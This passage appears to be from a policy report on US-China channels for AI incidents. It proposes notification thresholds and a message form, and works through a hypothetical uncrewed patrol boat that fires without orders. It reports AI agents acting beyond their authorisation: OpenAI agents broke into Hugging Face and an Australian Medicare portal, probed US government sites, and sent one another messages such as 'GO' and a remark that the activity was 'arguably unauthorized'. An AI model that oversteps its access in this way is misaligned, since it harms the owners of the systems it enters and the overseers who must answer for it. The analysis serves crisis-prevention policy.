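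Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and the days when the two companies worked out whose agents were responsible. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on OpenAI to learn who there knew what, and when. In the Australian case, outsiders can use the tabled emails to check at least what happened after the company's message arrived.

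### The same intrusion during a confrontation

The two intrusions resemble Ruhl's scenario of a civilian laboratory's runaway system. But Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is an American company, so how a rival state would have interpreted the intrusions can only be inferred.

Suppose the Medicare portal belonged to B, the company was in A, and the agent got in on the fourth day of the standoff at the reef. This time B's analysts notice that somebody read settings, listed files, wrote a small test file and left. A careful spy might do the same before coming back to do damage. After the July break-in, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). Carreira knew by then whose agent it was, but an analyst in B who did not know might find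 the caution more alarming than clumsiness.

B's analysts would probably also assume that people were directing the intrusion. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its agents had behaved in ways seen in coordinated attacks by human groups, and that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction. Until B's analysts drop that assumption, they will take skilled, coordinated activity from A's territory for the work of A's government.

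B's leader then telephones A's leader, who asks A's intelligence services and AI companies. On 17 July OpenAI could have answered honestly that it knew of no involvement. If A had passed this on as "nothing in our country did this", the statement would have been false, as OpenAI would have discovered three days later. A can safely say that it is still asking its companies and, once it has checked, that its own agencies did not order the intrusion.

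Sharing the agents' logs might not settle whether a person directed them. In the messages that OpenAI published, one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared the next step, and another reasoned that it should ask permission. Later an agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. One agent noted that the activity was "arguably unauthorized". An engineer sees programs influencing one another in these messages, but a suspicious intelligence officer could see a chain of command and would want proof that no person had written the orders.

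B would most likely treat the intrusion as ordinary spying, if it noticed at all. Rival governments already break into each other's networks without going to war, and a health statistics portal has little military value. An intrusion would be more dangerous if the agent's task led it to a port, a power company or a military supplier, because B might then connect the intrusion with the ships at the reef.

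A government can also mistake an intrusion by a domestic company for a foreign one. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites. Probing is less serious than breaking in, but if American officials had noticed it during a confrontation with China, they might have suspected Beijing. China could have denied it, but only OpenAI could have cleared up the mistake.

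### What a government can pass on

OpenAI wrote directly to an agency of a friendly country. That would be harder between rivals. A ministry would have good reason to suspect an unexpected email from a company in a rival country, and the company might hesitate to describe a weakness in the other country's systems without asking its own government first. The notice would more likely go through the company's government, which would first need the company to report the incident. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September, partly in response to these events, also depends on companies reporting incidents to their governments.

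Australia plans to make such reports compulsory. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the government announced on 10 November that developers of the most capable models operating in the country would have to report incidents promptly and give independent evaluators access, and that a new safety regulator would enforce the rules. The parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon then used its final report to call for clear reporting deadlines. None of this is law yet, and the government has indicated that legislation would come in 2027. OpenAI said it would welcome a duty to report, which Kwon thought would set "clear expectations".

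A reporting duty in Australia would inform the Australian government, which helps when Australia is the victim. But the developer's home government most needs the report so that it can warn a rival, and for OpenAI that is the United States government.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet. If Services Australia would never have found the breach, OpenAI could have sent no email and avoided a prime minister's speech, a parliamentary hearing and an inquiry into whether it had broken the law. The committee proposes extending what it calls limited-use protection. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on what they found. A harsher rule would mainly affect companies that report their own breaches, although the proposal may look lenient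 towards a company that has broken into a government server.

Better reporting by companies would also make A's answer more informative to B, whether A admits an accident or says that no company has reported one. Suppose B finds an intrusion and thinks that a stray company agent and a government operation are equally likely. Suppose also that A's companies have noticed and reported 20% of their accidents in time, and that A falsely blames a company after 5% of its operations. If A names a company, B should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident to 80%. If A names nobody, B should lower it only to 46%, because the company may not have noticed the accident. If companies reported 80% of their accidents in time, B's estimate should rise to 94% when A names a company and fall to 17% when it doesn't.

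Governments would not want to pass on every report, so two governments would need to agree on a threshold. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The number may grow, because the company is still reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of data to search and is spending more than $500,000 a day on the work. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

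The size of these searches points to a limit of any reporting duty, which can start only once a company discovers an incident. A deadline of 24 hours from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about a month, to 12 August. Only monitoring the agent while it was running could have shortened the 54 days before that.

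## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They have published only a few sentences about it. By late November, there was no public sign that the channel was operational.

### From Geneva to New York

The two governments recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry, as reported in the Taiwanese newspaper 工商時報's *陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行 陸：對陸限制打壓表明嚴正立場*, said one of its department heads chaired the talks with one official from the State Department and one from the White House. China also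 sent people from its science, industry, internet and economic planning agencies. The ministry listed nobody from either country's defence ministry, so the officials who would have to explain a weapon malfunction apparently did not attend.

The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China also used the meeting to protest American restrictions on its AI industry. Both sides said they wanted to continue, but they held no second round under President Biden.

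When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the principle "a good place to start". Sandia rated it the most significant result of talks that had otherwise produced modest results. The agreement gave neither government a way to check the other's conduct or report an accident.

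When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to agree on best practices and keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors, according to 世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*.

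*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes a summer of planning for the talks, based on anonymous sources who had been briefed on it. US officials wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. They also wanted to complain about distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and which they accuse Chinese companies of doing without permission. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out the Chinese on the American proposals. Chinese officials saw the talks as a major result for the coming summit, which gave them a reason to reach some agreement by then.

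Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed to a formal dialogue that would include an "incident line". He expected the two sides to discuss protocols next and to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors". They had therefore agreed to set up the line before agreeing on its purpose. The Soviet-American hotline had a narrower purpose from the start, which was to let leaders write to each other in emergencies.

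Bessent and He also run the two countries' trade talks, so the AI dialogue has negotiators who meet often and have their leaders' confidence. But this overlap also means the next tariff dispute could halt the AI dialogue, much as a visit to Taiwan led China to cancel military talks in 2022.

### Two texts that nearly match

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi said that AI development should always be under human control.

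The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on 25 September, Washington time. Its wording is available in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list of eight points the next day, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the part on AI in English. The two versions compare as follows:

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence", which the leaders "agreed to use" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
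| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| What it will discuss | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "the next round to be held in November" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

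The two governments agree on the substance, which has some value because they often publish conflicting accounts of their meetings. Both said they had agreed to establish the channel, so neither claimed that it already existed.

The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to the term, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

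This was a polite way to avoid an argument, and it does no harm as long as both sides mean the same technology. Washington seems to use the new term for AI in general, but the White House applied it to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. The image classifier in A's patrol boat is certainly AI, yet few engineers would call it super intelligent. If A and B had copied the two texts, an official in B could argue that the shooting was an AI-related incident while one in A argued that it was not an SI incident. A forged video of a general would raise the same problem. Attaching a list of examples that both governments accept would easily prevent this, whatever each calls the technology.

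The two descriptions of the next meeting are also open to interpretation. An "exchange" could be a conversation about AI between the two presidents, whereas a "round" suggests a meeting of the negotiating teams. The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' next meeting.

At the foreign ministry's briefing on 28 September, a journalist suggested that the new mechanism owed more to American ideas than to Chinese ones, because China had supported broad international cooperation on AI, including ethical standards, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute this. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and said China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to 經濟通's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. China seems to have accepted a narrow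 arrangement while still arguing for a wider one.

### November

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said only that they had agreed to establish a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. "Serious" was a new qualification, but he did not say how much harm would make an incident serious.

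Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control".

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed "that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

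A patrol boat's decision to fire is a military decision, but one burst is hardly a major operation, so the first version would forbid A's boat from firing by itself and the last would allow it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons. The admiral who approved the boat's firing rules a month before it sailed was in a sense involved in the shooting, even though he was unaware of it when it happened.

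Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account. The Global Times did not mention military decisions in its report of the meeting. Xi's remark about human control does not amount to confirmation, because he had used nearly the same words at the White House in September and at a conference in Shanghai in July. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is better supported, since CSIS notes that both governments made it.

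American officials added few details. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety", but the White House did not answer a request for details (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its use of military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after the Washington summit (Frudd, 2026). Such a command could keep people involved in every major decision, but a Chinese planner would probably give its budget and weapons more weight than Trump's television interview.

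Like the safeguard that Keating's team chose in the Hoover game, a public promise of human involvement would make a later claim of accident harder to believe. The promise is still worth making if it prevents some shootings. Governments could reduce the drawback by also promising that, if a system fires without an order, they will say so within the hour and take similar systems out of service, for example.

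It is unclear whether the dialogue met its November deadline. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said that the two sides were preparing the next round through their trade consultations and had set it for 27 November, but it named no source for the date. The report counted the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round, which would explain why both governments wrote of the "next" one. If the November round took place, neither government seems to have publicised any result.

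Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The plans reported in November concerned trade. The two still had to settle tariff cuts and decide what would follow a tariff truce they had extended by only two months. Nobody had said publicly that the presidents would use the meeting to open the channel.

### What nobody has announced

A duty officer could not yet work from what the two governments have published:

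| Question | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | An "SI" or "AI-related" incident, and in Bessent's speech a serious one | Any threshold or list of examples |
| Who sends and receives it? | Bessent and He negotiated the arrangement | Which agency, and which staff, will run it |
| At what hours? | Nothing | Whether anyone will be on duty at night |
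| Must the other side reply? | The two sides will alert each other | Any duty to acknowledge a message or answer it |
| Does it cover military incidents? | Neither text includes or excludes them | Who would handle a misfire by an armed system |

The lack of a duty to reply matters most, because Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered. A line that let either side send alerts without requiring a reply could still be useful, because the receiver would learn something from them. But the sender would not know whether anyone had read the message.

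Military incidents are probably outside the channel, at least at first. In September, Bessent named runaway agents and non-state actors as the dangers, and the American agenda that Chen described concerned cyberattacks and AI companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, as a separate item, that the two governments had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They may therefore expect to handle an incident such as a misfiring drone through military channels.

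Separate channels make sense for incidents that are easy to classify, but they cause problems in an intrusion like those of the summer, when the victim cannot tell at first whether a company's agent or a foreign military is responsible. Suppose China finds software from an American address inside a shipyard that builds both ferries and warships. If Chinese officials treat it as an AI incident, they would ask for an explanation through the civilian channel. If they treat it as an attack, they might say nothing and let the armed forces respond. Meanwhile, the American company might have reported an accident to an agency in Washington that has no connection with the military line. The people running each channel would need the other's telephone number and permission to pass messages between the two.

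### A first step, or close to the last

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology as the Washington summit ended, hours before the White House published its fact sheet. They noted that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had already announced plans for an incident line. They recommended that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Hotlines that carry daily traffic have a better record than others, which gives this recommendation some support.

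Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, had told Chen before the September talks that it was "now or never". After the summit he told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He said one likely reason for a message would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without authorisation. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events.

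Others interviewed by VOA imagined different uses for the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought that anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. An incident in which an agent reads some files and leaves would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. Specialists in one country differ this much, so officials in two rival governments probably need to work through examples together before either can rely on the other to send a message.

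Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was less hopeful. He said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and neither wants to help the other. McGuire still thought talking could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

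The events of November fit his view fairly well. Eight weeks after the summit, the presidents met again and came away with a principle that only one side has described, in three different versions. But two months is a short time to judge a channel. Washington and Moscow had their hotline running about ten weeks after they agreed to it in 1963, but their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened the year after the 1987 agreement. Besides the machines, cables and translators that the hotline needed, the AI channel also needs a definition of an incident and a supply of reports from companies, which may take longer to arrange.

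Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Each side would learn what alarms the other, though this would not tell a duty officer what to write. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, told Chen that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The question was reasonable, because American AI agents had broken into systems on two continents that summer.

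### The Chinese case for talking

Three weeks before the summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, set out a Chinese argument for the dialogue in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao warned that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack, and added that an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain an American accident, the intrusion at Hugging Face. The two governments had no way to talk about the accident at the time.

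Xiao was just as direct about the distrust. American officials had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and had restricted imports of Chinese robots and power equipment on security grounds. China's vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao feared that such moves could ruin the dialogue and advised both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

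Washington did not follow that advice. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The same day, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China still went ahead with the meeting, which suggests that it values the contact, though Xi was also hosting the summit and would not have wanted to spoil it.

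Xiao also criticised Beijing for requesting technical talks without publishing an agenda of its own. The Americans therefore shaped most of the proposals, which may partly explain why the result looked so American to the journalist who questioned Guo.

Bessent gave the Chinese a further reason for caution in the interview where he announced the military understanding. According to Frudd, he called Chinese models dangerous and said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from them. That is hard to reconcile with the summer's events, since the agents at Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal were OpenAI's. In September Bessent himself had held OpenAI's managers responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A Chinese official deciding whether to report that a Chinese company's agent has strayed into an American network may now wonder whether Washington would treat the report as a confession.

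Xiao suggested starting with a named emergency contact in each relevant agency, which the two governments could later build into a fuller system. They could exchange names without agreeing on what to call the technology or who is to blame for past attacks. The contact could also receive the first report about a Chinese agent and ask for its technical details before anyone comments publicly.

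## Writing the notification in advance

Xiao suggests that each agency have an emergency contact, and that person will need a message to send. Several groups have proposed channels for AI incidents, but they have published little about what the messages should say. Governments can draft most of a message in peacetime, because the other side needs to know much the same things whether a patrol boat has fired or a company's AI agent has broken into a network.

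### The proposals

Ruhl's 2024 proposal is the broadest. It calls for a hotline for both civilian and military AI, either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. It also calls for an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modelled on the American-Soviet agreement of 1971. This new agreement could also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. With notice of the patrol boat's deployment, B's captains would have known before the standoff that nobody was aboard. It is harder to imagine competitors giving each other notice of training runs, because each would reveal how fast it was moving.

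Elmgren and Koh proposed a narrower channel in mid-2026. Governments would use it voluntarily to exchange technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended cross-border effects. They would handle clearly hostile state acts through other channels. The proposal mentions three tiers for when and how governments would use the channel, but it does not define them.

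Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has done before. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, so that neither can demand concessions from the other for joining. However, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American laboratory losing control of a model than about a Chinese one doing so. If so, China has more to gain from the notices and less reason to demand anything in return for receiving them.

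In September 2026 Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue that would set up notification procedures and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. A coordinating group would oversee military and non-military subgroups, which would include engineers, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks survive when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. The precedent is imperfect because China cancelled meetings under the agreement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

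*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an unsigned one-page paper, gives the most specific numbers, with thresholds for harm and a 48-hour deadline. Politicians have taken up the general idea too. Senator Maria Cantwell called in October 2026 for a secure channel modelled on the Cold War hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*.

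### Civilian or military staff

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because they think political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. They suggest that the State Department, which already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, run the American side with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, whose officials could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain.

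The record only partly supports this argument. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out that after Pelosi's visit China suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as military ones. Governments may also find military contacts easier to accept than new institutions. At a UN workshop in May 2024, Puscas asked officials from a varied group of states to rate possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate averaged 3.4, while a new international mechanism for AI safety averaged 2.8. She presents the scores as illustrative, and the officials were not rating a line between Washington and Beijing.

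Chinese specialists are divided as well. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao advises against rushing into substantive military dialogue. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University wants regular channels on military AI that officials would use promptly after an accident.

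After the shooting at the reef, a purely civilian office in A would have to telephone the navy for every fact. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center partly solves this problem by pairing a director from the State Department with a deputy director who is a serving senior officer. Elmgren and Koh would copy the arrangement with a deputy from the AI testing centre, which would suit an incident involving a runaway agent. For the patrol boat incident, the office would also need a naval officer with a direct line to the operations centre.

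One office with both military and civilian staff seems better than two offices, because nobody would have to decide whether an incident was military before reporting it. China's armed forces might refuse to put an officer in a foreign ministry building. In that case, two offices could use the same form and reference numbers, so that each could continue an exchange the other had begun.

Either arrangement needs people who can judge what they read. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million. It adds that China has no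 specialised central body for AI safety and splits the work among several ministries and regulators.

### When to send a message

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have governments report an incident if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. An officer can apply these thresholds without guessing anyone's intentions. But they measure damage, and the risk of escalation depends more on how the other side sees the event. If the burst at the reef had wounded only one sailor, or missed, A would not have had to report it to B, although B would have been nearly as alarmed. The thresholds also cover incidents that B has no need to know about, such as a warehouse robot destroying $300,000 of goods inside A.

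A better trigger is whether the other government could reasonably take the event for a deliberate act against it. This is too vague for a duty officer at 06:45, so the two governments would have to attach examples. The examples could be sorted into three levels:

| Level | Examples | First message due | Who may send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An armed boat fires on the other side's ship, or drifts near it out of contact | 10 minutes after the operations centre learns of it | The duty officer |
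| Prompt | A company's agent broke into a network in the other country but has stopped | 24 hours after an official learns of it | The head of the office |
| Routine | Tests, planned deployments, findings from old incidents | Weekly | Any member of staff |

A notice about an agent that is still active in a power company's network would move up to the urgent level. Separate levels also help ensure that people on duty keep reading urgent notices quickly. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, and if all such notices carried the same label as a notice about a shooting, the people on duty would soon stop hurrying to read them.

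The notification deadline should run from when somebody discovers the incident. The one-page paper counts its 48 hours from the incident, a deadline nobody could have met for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took 54 days to notice. Even after discovery, a company may be slow to tell its government. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, and Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. If the company has 72 hours and the government another 24, a rival could wait four days for notification. Companies should therefore have to phone their government at once if their system is still active abroad.

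The receiver needs a deadline too. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, describes incident reporting as generally one-way, from a company to an authority. But when one rival sends another an urgent message, the receiver's duty officer should confirm it within ten minutes.

### Who may send it, and in what words

Clearance can easily take longer than the deadline allows. Suppose five offices must approve A's first message, and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. If they answer independently, there is a 33% chance that all five answer in time. Ministers can avoid this delay by approving the message's wording in peacetime and leaving blanks for the duty officer to fill in.

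The officer should be authorised to report only what the boat did, whether it is still dangerous, which offices he has asked and what B's ships should do. He may not name a cause, accuse B, offer money or apologise for the government. He will sometimes get a fact wrong, so the form should carry a fixed line saying that it is a first report and that details may change.

The wording also has to mean the same thing in both languages. Kimmel gives the example of Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI, which could mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. The Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian on the many Chinese definitions of "loss of control". It is safest to describe something a person can check. "No operator can send the boat a command" is easier to translate than "we have lost control of the boat", and B's officers are less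 likely to dispute it.

Governments can write the form before they agree on a full set of definitions. Puscas mentions that European and North American states agreed in 2013 to exchange lists of their national cyber terms, with a common glossary as a later aim. States also developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Each government could have its own translators translate the other's version of the form back into the original language, and the two governments could then settle any sentences that came out differently.

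### The form

Qi Haotian's essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues has the fullest published list of contents. He wants the channel to verify whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to settle blame immediately. His template has a time window, the affected sector, preliminary confidence in the attribution, signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem. The one-page paper proposes sending a short summary with the nature of the failure, the impact, whether the system is contained, follow-up measures and a model card (a standard description of an AI model).

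Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on three existing schemes, the OECD's common reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and CSET's framework for classifying AI harm. These are useful for describing a system and the damage it did. Their purpose is to help people record and compare incidents, though, and a crisis message also has to deal with intent and tell a captain what to do. A form for both kinds of incident could look like this:

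| Field | What the sender enters | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the system did, and to whom | The 1986 nuclear accident convention and AI incident formats |
| Time and place | When it happened, when the sender learned of it, and the position or network | The 1986 convention and Qi's time window |
| System | Type, owner, and whether it is armed or crewed | AI incident formats such as the OECD's |
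| Human order | Which offices the sender has asked, and their answers | New, though Qi's attribution field is close |
| Still running | Stopped, running under control, running out of contact, or unknown | The one-page paper's containment status, with more options |
| Steps taken | Completed actions, with times | Qi's template and the one-page paper |
| Request | What the other side should do now | New |
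| Unknowns | What the sender has not established | New, in the spirit of the 1971 agreement on unexplained incidents |
| Next update | A clock time | The 1986 convention's follow-up reports, with a fixed time added |
| Authentication | Reference number, digital signature and a number to call back | Hotline practice and Qi's signs of spoofing |

The form has no field for the cause, which belongs under "unknowns" in the first hour. An empty field labelled "cause" would tempt a tired officer to write "malfunction". The form also leaves out the model card, which engineers could exchange later.

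The "human order" field needs prepared wording for a bad answer as well as a good one, because officials would find the bad answer very hard to write for the first time during a crisis. If A's navy discovers that a local commander did order the shot, the message would have to be something like "A commander at our northern base ordered the shot without our government's approval. We have removed him from command."

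The same fields work for an intrusion. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach through a government on 12 August, it would have listed 18 June as the date of entry, 11 August as the date of discovery (both in American time), and the portal's name as the place. The request could have been "Please close this weakness and keep your access records." Whether the agent had seen any credentials would have gone under "unknowns".

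### A draft that would make things worse

Suppose A has no form, and an official in its foreign ministry writes this at 06:50:

> An unmanned platform fired shots near the reef this morning because of a technical malfunction. No hostile act was intended. We regret the incident and call on all parties to show restraint.

B's officials would first ask how A could know after only ten minutes that the boat had malfunctioned, when it is not responding. They might conclude that A had prepared the excuse before the shooting. If A's engineers later found that the boat had followed its rules, the first line would also be false. "No hostile act was intended" makes a claim about everyone in A's chain of command, but the duty officer has checked only his own operations centre.

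"Near the reef" would sound evasive to people who know that the rounds went into a wheelhouse, and "all parties" suggests that the cutter was partly to blame. The worst fault is that the draft doesn't warn B that the boat is armed and out of contact, so a second cutter might come to help the wounded and sail into the boat's range.

### Ten minutes, one hour, one day

With the form in front of him, A's duty officer could send this at 06:50, under a header with the reference number and the boat's last known position:

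> This is an urgent first report, and details may change. At 06:40 our uncrewed patrol boat fired on your coast guard cutter. The boat is armed, we cannot contact it, and it may fire again. Please keep your vessels five miles from it and do not board it. We have checked only our operations centre, and it gave no order to fire. We do not know why the boat fired. We will write again at 07:45. Please have your duty officer telephone ours and read back the boat's position and the five-mile distance.

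In the notification, the danger and the request come before anything about intent, because a captain may need them within minutes. The message is unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether the shot was deliberate, since an attacker could have sent the same one, but it could still keep the second cutter out of range.

B's duty officer calls at 06:56, reads back the position and corrects it. His crew can see the boat moving slowly south, which A did not know. He adds that two sailors are wounded and that his government will reply by 08:00.

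A's second message goes out at 07:45, as promised:

> The boat is still armed and out of contact. Please stay five miles away. We have now also asked our fleet headquarters and the boat's home base, and neither ordered the shot. We have not yet reached the officer who loaded the boat's firing rules, and we have not ruled out an intruder. At 07:15 we ordered our eleven other boats of this type back to port. The slowest should arrive by about 15:00. We will send a crewed ship to disable the boat only after agreeing the ship's route with you. We are sorry that your sailors were hurt. We will write again at 09:00.

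A minister has had time to approve the apology. B can check the recall by satellite. The sentence about the crewed ship matters because B could easily think a warship heading for the reef was the second stage of an attack.

Suppose that the two governments agree on the route, A's crew disables the boat that afternoon, and engineers read part of its records overnight. At 06:40 the next day, A could write:

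> We disabled the boat at 16:20 yesterday and have unloaded its gun. The records we have read show that the boat fired under rules our navy loaded before it sailed. We have found no order from a person to fire and no sign of an intruder, but we are still looking. We do not yet know why the boat treated your cutter as a threat. Our other boats of this type will stay in port for at least 30 days, and we will tell you a day before any of them sails. Your experts may inspect the boat from 10:00 tomorrow. We will pay for your sailors' treatment whatever the cause. We will write again at 18:00.

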